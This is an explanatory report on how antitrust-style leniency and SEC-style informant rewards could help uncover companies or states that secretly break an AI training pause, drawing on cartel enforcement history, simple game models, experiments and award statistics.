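# Leniency and Informant Rewards for Exposing Secret Violations of an AI Pause

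## Secret violations of an AI pause and the people who would know about them

Leniency and informant rewards are two legal tools for uncovering secret offences. Leniency is a promise to waive or reduce the penalty of a participant who confesses, usually only the first to do so. Competition authorities offer it to members of price-fixing cartels. An informant reward is money for information that leads to a penalty, often a share of that penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays such rewards. Both tools are relevant to any agreement among governments or companies to slow or halt the most advanced AI work, because one party could continue in secret and the others would need a way to find out.

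Suppose a company has accepted a legal halt on large training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new AI model. The company gives inspectors a list of its data centres, and they find nothing wrong at any of them. But a subsidiary has leased a warehouse that is not on the list, installed several thousand AI chips there and begun training the next model. Similarly, a defence ministry whose country has signed a treaty requiring the same halt could install the chips on a military base with the approval of the head of government.

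Both are examples of covert defection, which means secretly continuing AI work that a pause agreement forbids while appearing to comply. A pause agreement is any binding rule, including a national statute or a treaty, that limits or halts specified AI development. A covert defector continues to benefit from its rivals' restraint, whereas rivals can respond at once to a government that announces its withdrawal. The verifier is the national or international body that checks whether parties comply.

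Besides companies and states, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers violations by rogue academics and small groups, who may act from ideology. He expects the academics and small groups to make slow progress, if any. Companies and state projects are the harder problem because they have the money and staff to catch up with the leaders.

### Why a party would cheat

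The leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In an open race, a company that trains for six months mostly keeps its place because its rivals are training too. If it trained for six months while its rivals paused, a company that began three months behind would end up three months ahead. The more faithfully the others comply, the more it gains.

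A lead of a few months might not justify the legal risk if rivals could catch up once the pause ended. But AI that does AI research could make the lead last. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once AI systems run the research, a feedback loop could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A developer that entered this loop first might keep its lead permanently.

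How much a secret project could gain this way depends on how far a shortage of chips holds back AI research, which Scher says nobody has settled publicly. He cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or the equivalent. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project that wants to overtake the frontier has to test at scale. If chips are the bottleneck, only a project big enough to be hard to hide would gain from cheating.

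Greed need not be the motive for secretly violating a pause. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it ought to keep going. Similarly, a ministry that suspects a rival state of running a secret project can justify its own as insurance.

### Pause proposals in December 2026

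No pause agreement was in force in early December 2026, though calls to slow down had become common, including many from inside the industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, after Amodei proposed his pacing plan, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

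Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But his proposals for legislation do contain limits, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would count as a pause agreement, and it would be easier to break in secret than a ban on training, since a company would need no extra building to start using its own model too early. Hours after the sequel appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

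The commitments AI companies actually made were voluntary and milder than a pause. On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones they agreed to, none of which limits training: an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

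The binding proposals have not taken effect. Congress has not passed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, have drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. The treaty would also ban clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. A rough calculation shows why this second limit is so low. At half its rated speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited line, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political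 will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

US companies also can't easily agree to a pause among themselves. Felstead explains that a formal agreement between competitors to stop developing products risks counting as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. A law requiring developers to stop would largely remove that obstacle, but in June 2026 he saw no sign of one. Antitrust law, which supplies the model for leniency, could therefore also treat a private pause as a cartel, so a pause that binds US companies would probably have to come from a statute or a treaty.

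A voluntary delay at Anthropic shows how hard it is to check a pause from outside. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The post still argues that the company moved something, because its stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators whom the company lets in could help check such claims, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, judges that developers are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised. For now, Anthropic's own staff are best placed to confirm the delay.

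### Who would know

An insider is anyone whose work gives them knowledge of a violation, including staff, contractors, suppliers and officials. An informant is an insider who reports the violation to an outside authority. The most detailed account of who these people would be is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed. It groups violations by what the violator conceals and lists, for each group, some of the people who would have information about them.

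| What the violator does | Who would have information |
|---|---|
| Declares an AI project but describes it falsely | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; executives, managers and officials who order or coordinate the deception; engineers who defeat monitoring devices |
| Runs a secret project in a data centre that the verifier knows about | Researchers and engineers on the secret project, or on a permitted project that serves as its cover; the executives, managers and officials behind it; engineers who defeat monitoring devices; staff who oversee or manage the computing cluster |
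| Uses a data centre that the verifier does not know about | Researchers and engineers, as above; the executives, managers and officials behind it; people who divert chips or defeat other checks; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; designers of the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The warehouse and the military base both belong in the bottom row, which has the longest list. Moving a run out of a declared data centre hides it from inspectors, but it requires builders, electricity suppliers and someone to pay the invoices. Further concealment can involve more people. For example, Baker and colleagues note that a violator who builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how. Defeating monitoring hardware takes hardware security researchers, and one academic they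 interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students.

These people know different things. A researcher on the secret run knows what the model is and roughly how much computation has gone into it. An electrician knows that a warehouse draws an unusual amount of power, which is not a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees confidentially check the declarations that relate to their own work. An electrician who saw the list of declared sites could notice that hers was missing, even if she knew nothing about AI.

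It is harder to estimate how many insiders there would be. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers named for some prominent models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for the Gemini family. These counts are low in that they leave out most data-centre and supplier staff. But a violator, unlike those companies, would have reason to keep its team small. A training run that barely crosses the treaty limit on a thousand chips would presumably need far fewer people than one that aims to overtake the field. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide, a pool small enough to make it harder for a large secret project to recruit unnoticed.

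As AI systems take over engineering and research, fewer insiders will understand the work well. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as the leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Most of them would be people who ordered the violation or who know least about its purpose. Baker and colleagues also say that loyalty and compartmentalisation (telling each person only what the job requires) could keep people from informing, and that no incentive may be enough to overcome a determined effort of that kind.

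### What an authority can offer them

An authority that wants these people, or their employer, to come forward can offer four different things, which public discussion often runs together.

Whistleblower protection is a legal safeguard against retaliation, but it doesn't include payment or immunity for the informant's own part in a violation. If the electrician reports the warehouse and her employer dismisses her, a court can order the company to take her back. Informant rewards add a payment, which Scher models on the SEC's programme. That programme pays 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, a procurement clerk whose invoices led to a $100 million fine would receive $10 million to $30 million. Baker and colleagues would pay only when the verifier can independently confirm the allegation, because large rewards also tempt people to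 make false ones.

Leniency is offered to those who took part in a violation. Suppose a cloud-computing firm helped the AI company hide its training run, and both face heavy fines. If the cloud firm confesses first, it escapes its fine and the AI company pays in full. Self-disclosure means that an organisation reports its own violation in return for milder treatment, whether or not an accomplice might confess first. For example, a new chief executive might find the warehouse in the accounts and report it to the regulator, and the company would then pay a reduced fine.

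The right offer depends on what the insider has done and stands to lose. The electrician has broken no law and mainly needs to keep her livelihood. A researcher who trained the forbidden model may face prison, which Scher thinks could plausibly be a penalty under a research ban. Protection from dismissal is of little use to him, and if he is offered a reward without immunity, the evidence he provides could convict him. For someone who exposes a state project, the threat may come from the government itself, so Scher raises the possibility of asylum for the informant and their family, and Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of asylum for the informant.

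Each of these offers also needs an authority with power over the violator, such as the power to impose a fine and share it with the informant, waive a penalty or overrule a dismissal. A national regulator normally has such power over a company on its territory. It is much less clear who would have it over a defence ministry that runs a secret project on its own government's orders. The question is which of the four offers would work against a company, which would work against a state, and why.

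## Leniency: immunity for the first conspirator to confess

Leniency comes from antitrust law, where prosecutors have long faced the same problem a verifier would face under a pause agreement. A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Its members know what they agreed, while outsiders see only the prices, which could have risen for innocent reasons. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice therefore offers one member immunity in return for evidence against the others.

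### How the US policy developed

The Division introduced its first leniency programme in 1978. A company that reported its own violation before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors had discretion to refuse, so the company's lawyers could not tell it in advance what would happen if it confessed. The programme drew about one application a year and exposed no international cartels, according to *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004), a speech by the Division's then director of criminal enforcement.

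Anne Bingaman, who then ran the Division, announced a revision on 10 August 1993. She said in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993) that giving company lawyers greater assurance should induce more companies to come forward. Immunity became automatic for a company that met the conditions before any investigation had begun, and this automatic immunity covered all of its directors, officers and employees who cooperated. A company could now also qualify after an investigation had started. In 1994 the Division added a policy for individuals who confess on their own. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022), a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors, sets out three routes to leniency under the current rules.

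| Route | When it is open | Who escapes prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, for a company | The Division has no investigation and has heard of the conduct from nobody else | The company, and all current directors, officers and employees who cooperate fully |
| Type B, for a company | The company misses a condition of Type A, for example because an investigation has begun, but the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it | The company; prosecutors decide whether to spare its staff |
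| Individual | The Division has no investigation and has heard of the conduct from nobody else | The person who confesses |

A company on either corporate route must confess as a company, cooperate until the end and do its best to repay the victims. It must not have coerced others into the cartel or clearly been its leader or originator. Under a pause agreement, this last condition would probably exclude a company that planned a forbidden training run, but a cloud-computing firm that hid the run might still qualify for leniency.

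A marker holds an applicant's place in the queue for leniency. If a manufacturer's auditors find emails suggesting that its sales director fixed prices with two rivals, the company's lawyers can call the Division the same day, name their client, describe the product and the general nature of the conduct, and ask for a marker. While the company holds it, no other applicant can get one for the same conspiracy. The lawyers don't need proof of a crime at this stage, and the company can withdraw if they find there was none. If they find one, the company hands over enough evidence to receive a conditional leniency letter, then cooperates while the Division prosecutes the others. The Division normally issues the final letter after those prosecutions end.

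Prosecutors give no immunity to the company that comes second, even by a few hours. In *A Matter of Trust*, a speech he gave as a senior Division official, Powers gives the example of the canned-tuna cartel. StarKist, which did not obtain leniency, paid the statutory maximum fine of $100 million. Bumble Bee paid $25 million because it couldn't afford more, and a jury convicted its former chief executive. With leniency, either company would have paid no criminal fine and none of its employees would have faced prosecution. Powers stresses that applicants must be able to trust the promise of leniency, and says that the Division had revoked only one conditional grant in the programme's modern history, the one it gave the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen.

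A company also has to worry that its own staff will confess first. Hammond describes a secretary who tells the company's general counsel that she has passed on draft price lists for her boss. Even if no director took part and the board would happily fire the boss, the directors can't safely wait, because either the boss or the secretary could go to the Division and take the individual immunity. Few individuals apply, and Hammond values the individual policy mainly because it prompts companies to apply. Since July 2025 the Division has also offered payments to individuals who report cartels, which, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program Pays Early Dividends* (2026), adds to the pressure on companies to report first.

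The Department of Justice's latest revision of its leniency policy, in April 2022, was the first since 1993, according to *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility* (Price and Burnham, 2022). The 1993 text, *Corporate Leniency Policy*, required a company that discovered a violation to act promptly to end its part in it. The company could then keep quiet and apply for leniency only if exposure began to look likely. The 2022 text requires the company to report the violation promptly on discovering it and to improve its compliance programme. The reporting duty penalises waiting, but it could also deter some confessions. A company whose lawyers found incriminating emails a year ago may conclude that it has already forfeited immunity and has no reason to confess. A pause regulator that copied the rule would face the same trade-off, and might do better to reduce the benefit with each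 month of delay than to remove it entirely.

After the policy changed in 1993, applications to the Division rose from roughly one a year to more than one a month, according to the Department of Justice's *Status Report Corporate Leniency Program*. By 2004 Hammond put the increase at nearly twenty-fold. These figures come from the officials who ran the programme, and several things changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from making immunity automatic. Not every application revealed something new. Hammond says leniency applicants assisted the investigations behind over 90% of the $2.5 billion in US antitrust fines since 1997, but that includes investigations already under way. The Division had been investigating the vitamin cartel for more than two years, and had uncovered price-fixing in several smaller vitamin markets, before the French company Rhône-Poulenc applied.

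### A confession game for two firms

Hammond asks his audience to imagine that one of five cartel members is absent from an emergency meeting. The other four cannot tell whether he missed his plane or went to the prosecutors. If they wait to find out, they may lose the only immunity on offer. A simple game with two firms shows when this fear is strong enough to break a cartel.

Each firm either stays silent or confesses, without knowing what the other will do. Continued collusion is worth V to each firm, and the fine, F, is 100. If neither confesses, the authority has a 10% chance of convicting both (p = 0.1), so each faces an expected fine of 10. The first to confess pays nothing. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each pays 50 on average.

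| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays silent** | A gets V − 10, B gets V − 10 | A gets −100, B gets 0 |
| **Firm A confesses** | A gets 0, B gets −100 | A gets −50, B gets −50 |

Suppose first that there is no leniency. A firm that confesses convicts both itself and its partner, and each pays 100. If the partner is silent, confessing yields −100 instead of V − 10. If the partner has already confessed, the firm pays 100 whatever it does. Confession never makes a firm better off, so neither firm confesses, and a cartel is worth running whenever V exceeds the expected fine of 10.

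With leniency, a firm whose partner confesses does best to confess too, since confessing costs 50 on average and staying silent costs 100. Both firms confessing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Both staying silent is also an equilibrium if V exceeds 10. Any cartel worth running therefore has two equilibria, and which one occurs depends on how much each firm trusts the other.

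Let q be the probability a firm assigns to its partner staying silent. If the firm stays silent, its expected payoff is q(V − 10) − 100(1 − q). If it confesses, its expected payoff is −50(1 − q), because confessing against a silent partner yields 0. Silence is better when q is greater than 50/(V + 40). At V = 20, a firm must be more than 83% sure that its partner will stay silent, while 21% is enough at V = 200.

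An equilibrium is risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Setting q to one half gives V = 60, so silence is risk-dominant only if V exceeds 60. If V is between 10 and 60, a cartel that would be worth running can break up through mistrust alone.

In general the threshold is (p + ½)F. Doubling the fine to 200 raises it from 60 to 120, while doubling the chance of conviction to 20% raises it only to 70. Even if the authority had no chance of catching anyone by itself, the threshold would still be 50, whereas without leniency there would be no deterrence at all. The main attraction of leniency for a verifier is that it can make violators fear their accomplices even when inspections are unlikely to find a hidden data centre.

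But the scheme fails if V is large enough. At V = 1,000, a firm should stay silent even if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that its partner will stay silent too. If the fine is $100 million, the amount StarKist paid, silence becomes the safer choice once continued collusion is worth more than $60 million to each firm. A developer that expected a secret training run to give it a lasting lead in AI would surely value continued collusion at far more than that.

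Prison can partly make up for this, since it falls on individuals who receive only part of V. Hammond reports that the Division found cartels that operated profitably in Europe and Asia but avoided the US market, sometimes even though it was the biggest and potentially the most profitable. Members told investigators that their executives did not want to risk jail there. These members had reasons to please prosecutors, though Hammond says investigators verified their accounts.

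The game also assumes that the firms are identical and meet only once, whereas real cartel members deal with one another for years and can retaliate in the market. More importantly, the game requires two conspirators, and in an AI case it isn't obvious who the second would be. A later section discusses this question.

### Discounts, rewards and the race to confess

Leniency could also encourage cartels to form. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, model a programme that reduces fines for firms that give information to the authority. The programme gives firms a reason to break up a cartel, but it also lowers the expected fine for joining one. In the game, suppose the authority halves the fine for every firm that cooperates once an investigation is under way. The expected fine drops from 10 to 5, so a cartel worth 8 to each member becomes worth running. Motta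 and Polo still find conditions under which reduced fines improve enforcement, so their result is more a reason to design leniency carefully than a reason to reject it.

The US policy limits this danger by giving immunity to only one company per conspiracy, although later companies can still earn smaller reductions through plea agreements. The EU's programme, as Hammond described it in 2004, gave up to 50% off to companies that came too late for full immunity. Under a pause agreement, if a regulator promised every participant in a secret project a mild penalty for confessing, a company could likewise train in secret until inspectors got close, then confess and accept the penalty.

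Spagnolo (2004), in *Divide et Impera*, argues for a "courageous" programme that goes beyond immunity by giving the first firm to report sufficient information the fines that all the others pay. In the two-firm game, a lone confessor would then gain 100 instead of 0. Silence would be an equilibrium only if V exceeded 110. It would be the safer choice only if V exceeded 210, because two firms that both confess would break even on average, while a firm that stayed silent when the other confessed would still lose 100. The two firms could not jointly profit from setting up a cartel just to collect the reward, since one firm's gain is the other's fine.

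The difference is largest when V is large. If V is 1,000, a firm that fully trusted its partner would prefer to confess under ordinary leniency only if the fine exceeded 10,000. Under Spagnolo's scheme, a fine just above 909 would be enough. He concludes that a finite fine can achieve the best possible outcome this way. This assumes the fined firms can pay. Bumble Bee's reduced fine shows that they sometimes can't, which leaves less money for the reward.

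Spagnolo also explains why the "moderate" programmes that authorities run can work without rewards. They protect a defector from fines and make it riskier to join a cartel. They also protect the defector from punishment by its partners. Without leniency, if one member undercuts the agreed price, its partner can retaliate by reporting the cartel, though both are then fined. With leniency, a member that plans to undercut can report first and remove that threat.

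Gärtner and Zhou, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, credit the economist Joseph Harrington with the usual name for the race to confess, the "Race-to-the-Courthouse" effect. His *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008) treats the race as one of three effects of leniency on a cartel. First, immunity destabilises a running cartel by making it more attractive for a member to betray the others. Second, it reduces the average penalty that members expect when the cartel collapses, which is Motta and Polo's discount. Third, the race makes members confess when they would all have been better off keeping quiet, which raises what the losers can expect to pay. Which effect is strongest depends on the details, so theory alone can't establish that a leniency programme reduces the number of cartels.

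### Estimating the effect on cartels nobody has found

Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so leniency can't be tested by comparing the number of cartels before and after its introduction. A rise in discoveries might mean either that the authority has become better at finding cartels or that there are more of them to find.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, gets round this by tracking discoveries over time. He modelled cartel behaviour to predict how discoveries would respond to a change in detection or deterrence. He then tested the predictions on every indictment and information (a charge that prosecutors file without a grand jury) that the Division issued in cartel cases over a 20-year span around the 1993 revision. Discoveries rose soon after the revision and later fell below their earlier level. Miller concludes that this pattern is consistent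 with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

A simplified version of the reasoning shows why the later fall matters. Suppose there are 100 hidden cartels, the authority discovers 10% of them each year, and 10 new ones form each year. The authority then finds 10 a year, and the number of hidden cartels stays at 100. If leniency doubles the discovery rate to 20%, the authority finds 20 cartels in the first year. If 10 new ones keep forming each year, the number of hidden cartels falls and discoveries drift back towards 10, but never go below it. If leniency also deters some firms, so that only 6 cartels form each year, discoveries drop below 10 in the seventh year and settle near 6. An early peak followed by a fall below the original level therefore points to both better detection and fewer new cartels.

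But other causes could produce the same curve. If cartels had learned to hide better a few years after 1993, discoveries would also have fallen then. Powers says the Division has steadily added tools such as search warrants, informants and wiretaps since the 1990s, and these could account for part of the change. Miller's study also covers only one country and one policy date, so it has no comparison group without the revision.

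Harrington (2012), in a working paper with Chang, contrasts Miller's finding with that of Brenner (2009), who found no evidence that the EU's 1996 programme worked. The two programmes had different rules, so the studies don't necessarily conflict. Harrington also raises a drawback that a count of leniency cases would miss. Every application takes up prosecutors' time, and a large number could leave them less time to investigate cartels whose members have no intention of confessing.

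Gärtner and Zhou documented that leniency applications tend to arrive late, often well after the cartel has collapsed. The game predicts this, because V falls towards zero when a cartel stops making money, and below 10 silence is no longer an equilibrium even for firms that trust each other completely. Many of the cartels that leniency exposes may therefore have already ended. Such confessions still help to punish offenders and perhaps to deter others, but they don't stop a cartel in progress. Under a pause agreement, the equivalent would be a company that confessed to a secret training run after the run had failed or had already produced the model.

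### Laboratory cartels

Experimenters can see every cartel that forms, so they do not have the problem of hidden cartels. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo compared fines alone, fines with leniency, and fines with a reward for whistleblowers. In their experiment, subjects took the part of firms that could form cartels and set prices.

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but prices rose in those that did form. Subjects were willing to report a cartel and pay a fine themselves to punish a partner who had undercut them, and this threat of retaliation, which Spagnolo's theory describes, helped keep the others in line.

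Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone did, but it stabilised the ones that survived. The paper attributes this to subjects anticipating the lower prices that would follow a report, which gave them more to lose by confessing. Based on the game, selection could also contribute, because if a cartel survives only when V is high or its members trust each other, the survivors will tend to be the most profitable and the most loyal. Harrington's review of this literature likewise finds that experiments generally show leniency reducing cartel formation, and that some also show higher prices in the cartels that form anyway.

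The reward had the clearest effect, with prices falling to the competitive level. This agrees with Spagnolo's theory, though he was also one of the experimenters. In addition, a laboratory reward is always paid, whereas a real informant may wait years for an uncertain sum.

In a second experiment, published in 2015, Le Coq, Spagnolo and the same two co-authors tested what makes leniency deter cartels. With leniency, the size of the fine mattered most. A high fine had a strong deterrent effect even when the authority had no chance of discovering the cartel by itself. They attribute this to distrust, the fear that a partner will defect and report. Without leniency, the probability of detection and the expected fine mattered more, and subjects used low fines to punish defectors. These results match the game, where the threshold is still 50 when p is zero.

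Hammond would disagree about the fear of detection, which he lists as one of three requirements for a working programme, along with severe penalties and predictable treatment of applicants. He says cartel members who don't fear the authorities will not confess, however large the fine. He draws on a career of cases, while the experiment compared subjects under controlled conditions. Those subjects knew that a partner could report at any moment and had no long history with that partner. Executives who have met for years may need some outside shock before they begin to doubt one another. Hammond and the experiment may both be right in their own settings, but a verifier setting up a leniency programme should not count on distrust arising without inspections to prompt it.

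### Why applications have fallen

Most competition authorities now have a leniency programme, including 61 of the 66 that provide data to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Yet applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). Its later report *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights* gives yearly changes up to 2024 for a wider group of countries that excludes the United States. The figures in the right-hand column below are approximate because they are calculated by chaining those yearly changes.

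| Year | Change in applications on the previous year | Level, if 2015 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Applications have therefore declined, but unevenly. The OECD (2025) reports 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016, but the number fell by 20% in 2024, undoing more than half of the previous year's gain. A lawyers' note on JD Supra describes a multi-year fall in both US fines and companies coming forward before the 2022 revision, which it presents as an attempt to revive the programme.

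The pandemic explains the worst year, but not the fall between 2015 and 2019. Authorities carried out 64% fewer dawn raids (surprise searches of company offices) in 2020, and the OECD suggests that companies may have felt less need to confess while the risk of investigation was low. Raids more than doubled in 2021, and applications recovered over the next two years. This fits Hammond's view that confessions depend on a fear of detection, although it is a single episode and much else was changing.

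The OECD offers several other possible causes for the fall in applications. Applications may surge when a programme is new, as old cartels come forward, and then subside. Past cases may have deterred new cartels. Authorities may have relied too heavily on confessions and neglected their own detection work, leaving companies with less to fear. Criminal penalties could make conspirators guard more carefully against defection as well as making them more eager to defect. Cartels have also become more complex, which makes cooperation costlier and its outcome less predictable. Powers made a similar point about international cartels, where a company may have to confess and cooperate in several countries at once. Application counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the first two would suggest that leniency is working much better than the others would.

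Lawsuits by customers may be another cause. Immunity from a fine doesn't protect a company from claims for damages, and victims can learn from a confession whom to sue. Suppose that in the game every cartel member has to pay 30 in damages once the cartel comes to light, whether or not it confessed. Silence is then safer than confession whenever V exceeds 33, instead of 60. As a result, many cartels that mistrust would have broken up survive. In the United States, a successful applicant still has to pay damages, but it can limit its liability to the actual harm, while other members may owe three times as much.

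The timing only partly supports this explanation. According to a PYMNTS column, the fall in applications accelerated in several places that had recently made private claims easier, but the decline was similarly steep in the United States, which has had such claims for much longer. The problem might be smaller under a pause agreement, since a secret training run doesn't overcharge anybody. It would return if the law let rivals that had kept to the pause sue for the competitive position they lost.

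Leniency nonetheless remains important in cartel enforcement. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 began with a leniency applicant and 3% with a whistleblower, compared with 32% that began with a complaint and 25% on the authority's own initiative. The origin of another 29% was unknown. The report also covers abuse of dominance, in which a single powerful firm breaks the law and has no fellow conspirator to confess, so the leniency share for cartels alone is presumably higher. All three of the UK's cartel cases in 2025 began with a leniency application, as did two of the European Commission's three, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. In one of them, which involved car starter batteries, the first company to confess avoided a reported fine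 of $1.13 billion.

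## Informant rewards: paying insiders a share of the penalty

Leniency has little to offer an insider who has done nothing wrong. A prosecutor has no penalty to waive for the electrician who wired the hidden warehouse or a researcher who refused to join the forbidden training run. An informant reward gives such people a reason to come forward. It also works when only one company is involved, because an employee can report her own employer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) models its proposal for AI on the SEC's programme, as Scher does.

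### From tip to payment

Congress created the SEC's programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Suppose an analyst at a listed company discovers that it has booked sales that never took place. To qualify for an award, she has to tell the SEC voluntarily, which means before investigators ask her about the matter. Her information must be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and not, for example, from a newspaper. It must also lead to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency refuses claims when the tip never reached its enforcement staff or when the staff didn't use it. If the analyst fears her employer, a lawyer can submit the tip without giving her name.

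When the case ends, she files a claim, and the SEC awards her 10–30% of the money it collects. If 30% would be $5 million or less, she normally gets all of it, provided she did not take part in the fraud, delay unreasonably or obstruct the company's own reporting system. For larger awards, the SEC sets the percentage case by case, paying more for information that was important to the case and for continued help to investigators. It may also pay more for tips about violations abroad, which its staff find harder to detect.

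In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the SEC cut eight awards because the informant had waited too long, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A researcher who worked on a forbidden training run and reported it only after it finished could face both reductions.

The award is a share of what the SEC collects, which can be much less than the sanction it imposes. In one 2025 case, an informant explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order, so it paid the informant nothing. Awards come from a fund financed entirely by violators' penalties, so taxpayers don't have to pay for them.

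### Awards from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the programme's last three fiscal years. The 2025 award figures come from the SEC. The 2026 figures and the totals for all enforcement come from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). For 2024, the numbers of tips and recipients come from Beri and Baker, and the amount awarded comes from *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a post by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents claimants.

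| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Money awarded | Monetary relief from all SEC enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 47 | $255 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | over $60 million | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | over $158 million | $1.1 billion |

The SEC's total whistleblower awards fell by about three-quarters in fiscal 2025, to the lowest level since 2017, although the number of recipients barely changed. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By the end of that fiscal year, total awards had more than doubled. About a third of the total came from a single award of more than $50 million in April, which Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reports. Because the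 SEC pays only a few dozen people a year, a few large cases determine the total, and one year's rise or fall is weak evidence of how willing the SEC is to pay.

The fall in monetary relief to $1.1 billion may matter more. Awards come after sanctions, so the drop may not affect informants until later years, but someone deciding now whether to report would expect a share of a smaller total.

Most tips to the SEC earn no award. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips it received in fiscal 2025. Excluding those, the SEC received roughly 300 tips for each person it rewarded that year, though the awards were mostly for earlier tips.

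These figures can't show whether the programme reduced fraud, just as a count of leniency cases can't show how many cartels formed. Beri and Baker point to more than $4 billion in penalties the programme recovered between 2010 and 2023. That is good evidence that insiders bring the SEC cases worth pursuing, but much weaker evidence of deterrence, because investigators might have found some of those frauds anyway, and nobody knows how many companies decided against a fraud because an employee might report it.

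### An engineer's decision

Suppose an engineer knows that her company is training a model in breach of a pause agreement. Let p be the chance that her report leads to a sanction, s her share of it, and F the size of the sanction. L is what reporting costs her, including lost salary and shares, the difficulty of finding another job in the industry and the strain of a long case. If she cares only about money, she reports when

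p × s × F > L

Suppose an insider would lose $5 million by reporting, and her report has a 30% chance of leading to a sanction, of which she would receive 20%. If the sanction is $50 million, her award is worth $3 million on average and she stays silent, but if it is $500 million, the award is worth $30 million and she reports. Reporting becomes worthwhile for her when the sanction exceeds about $83 million.

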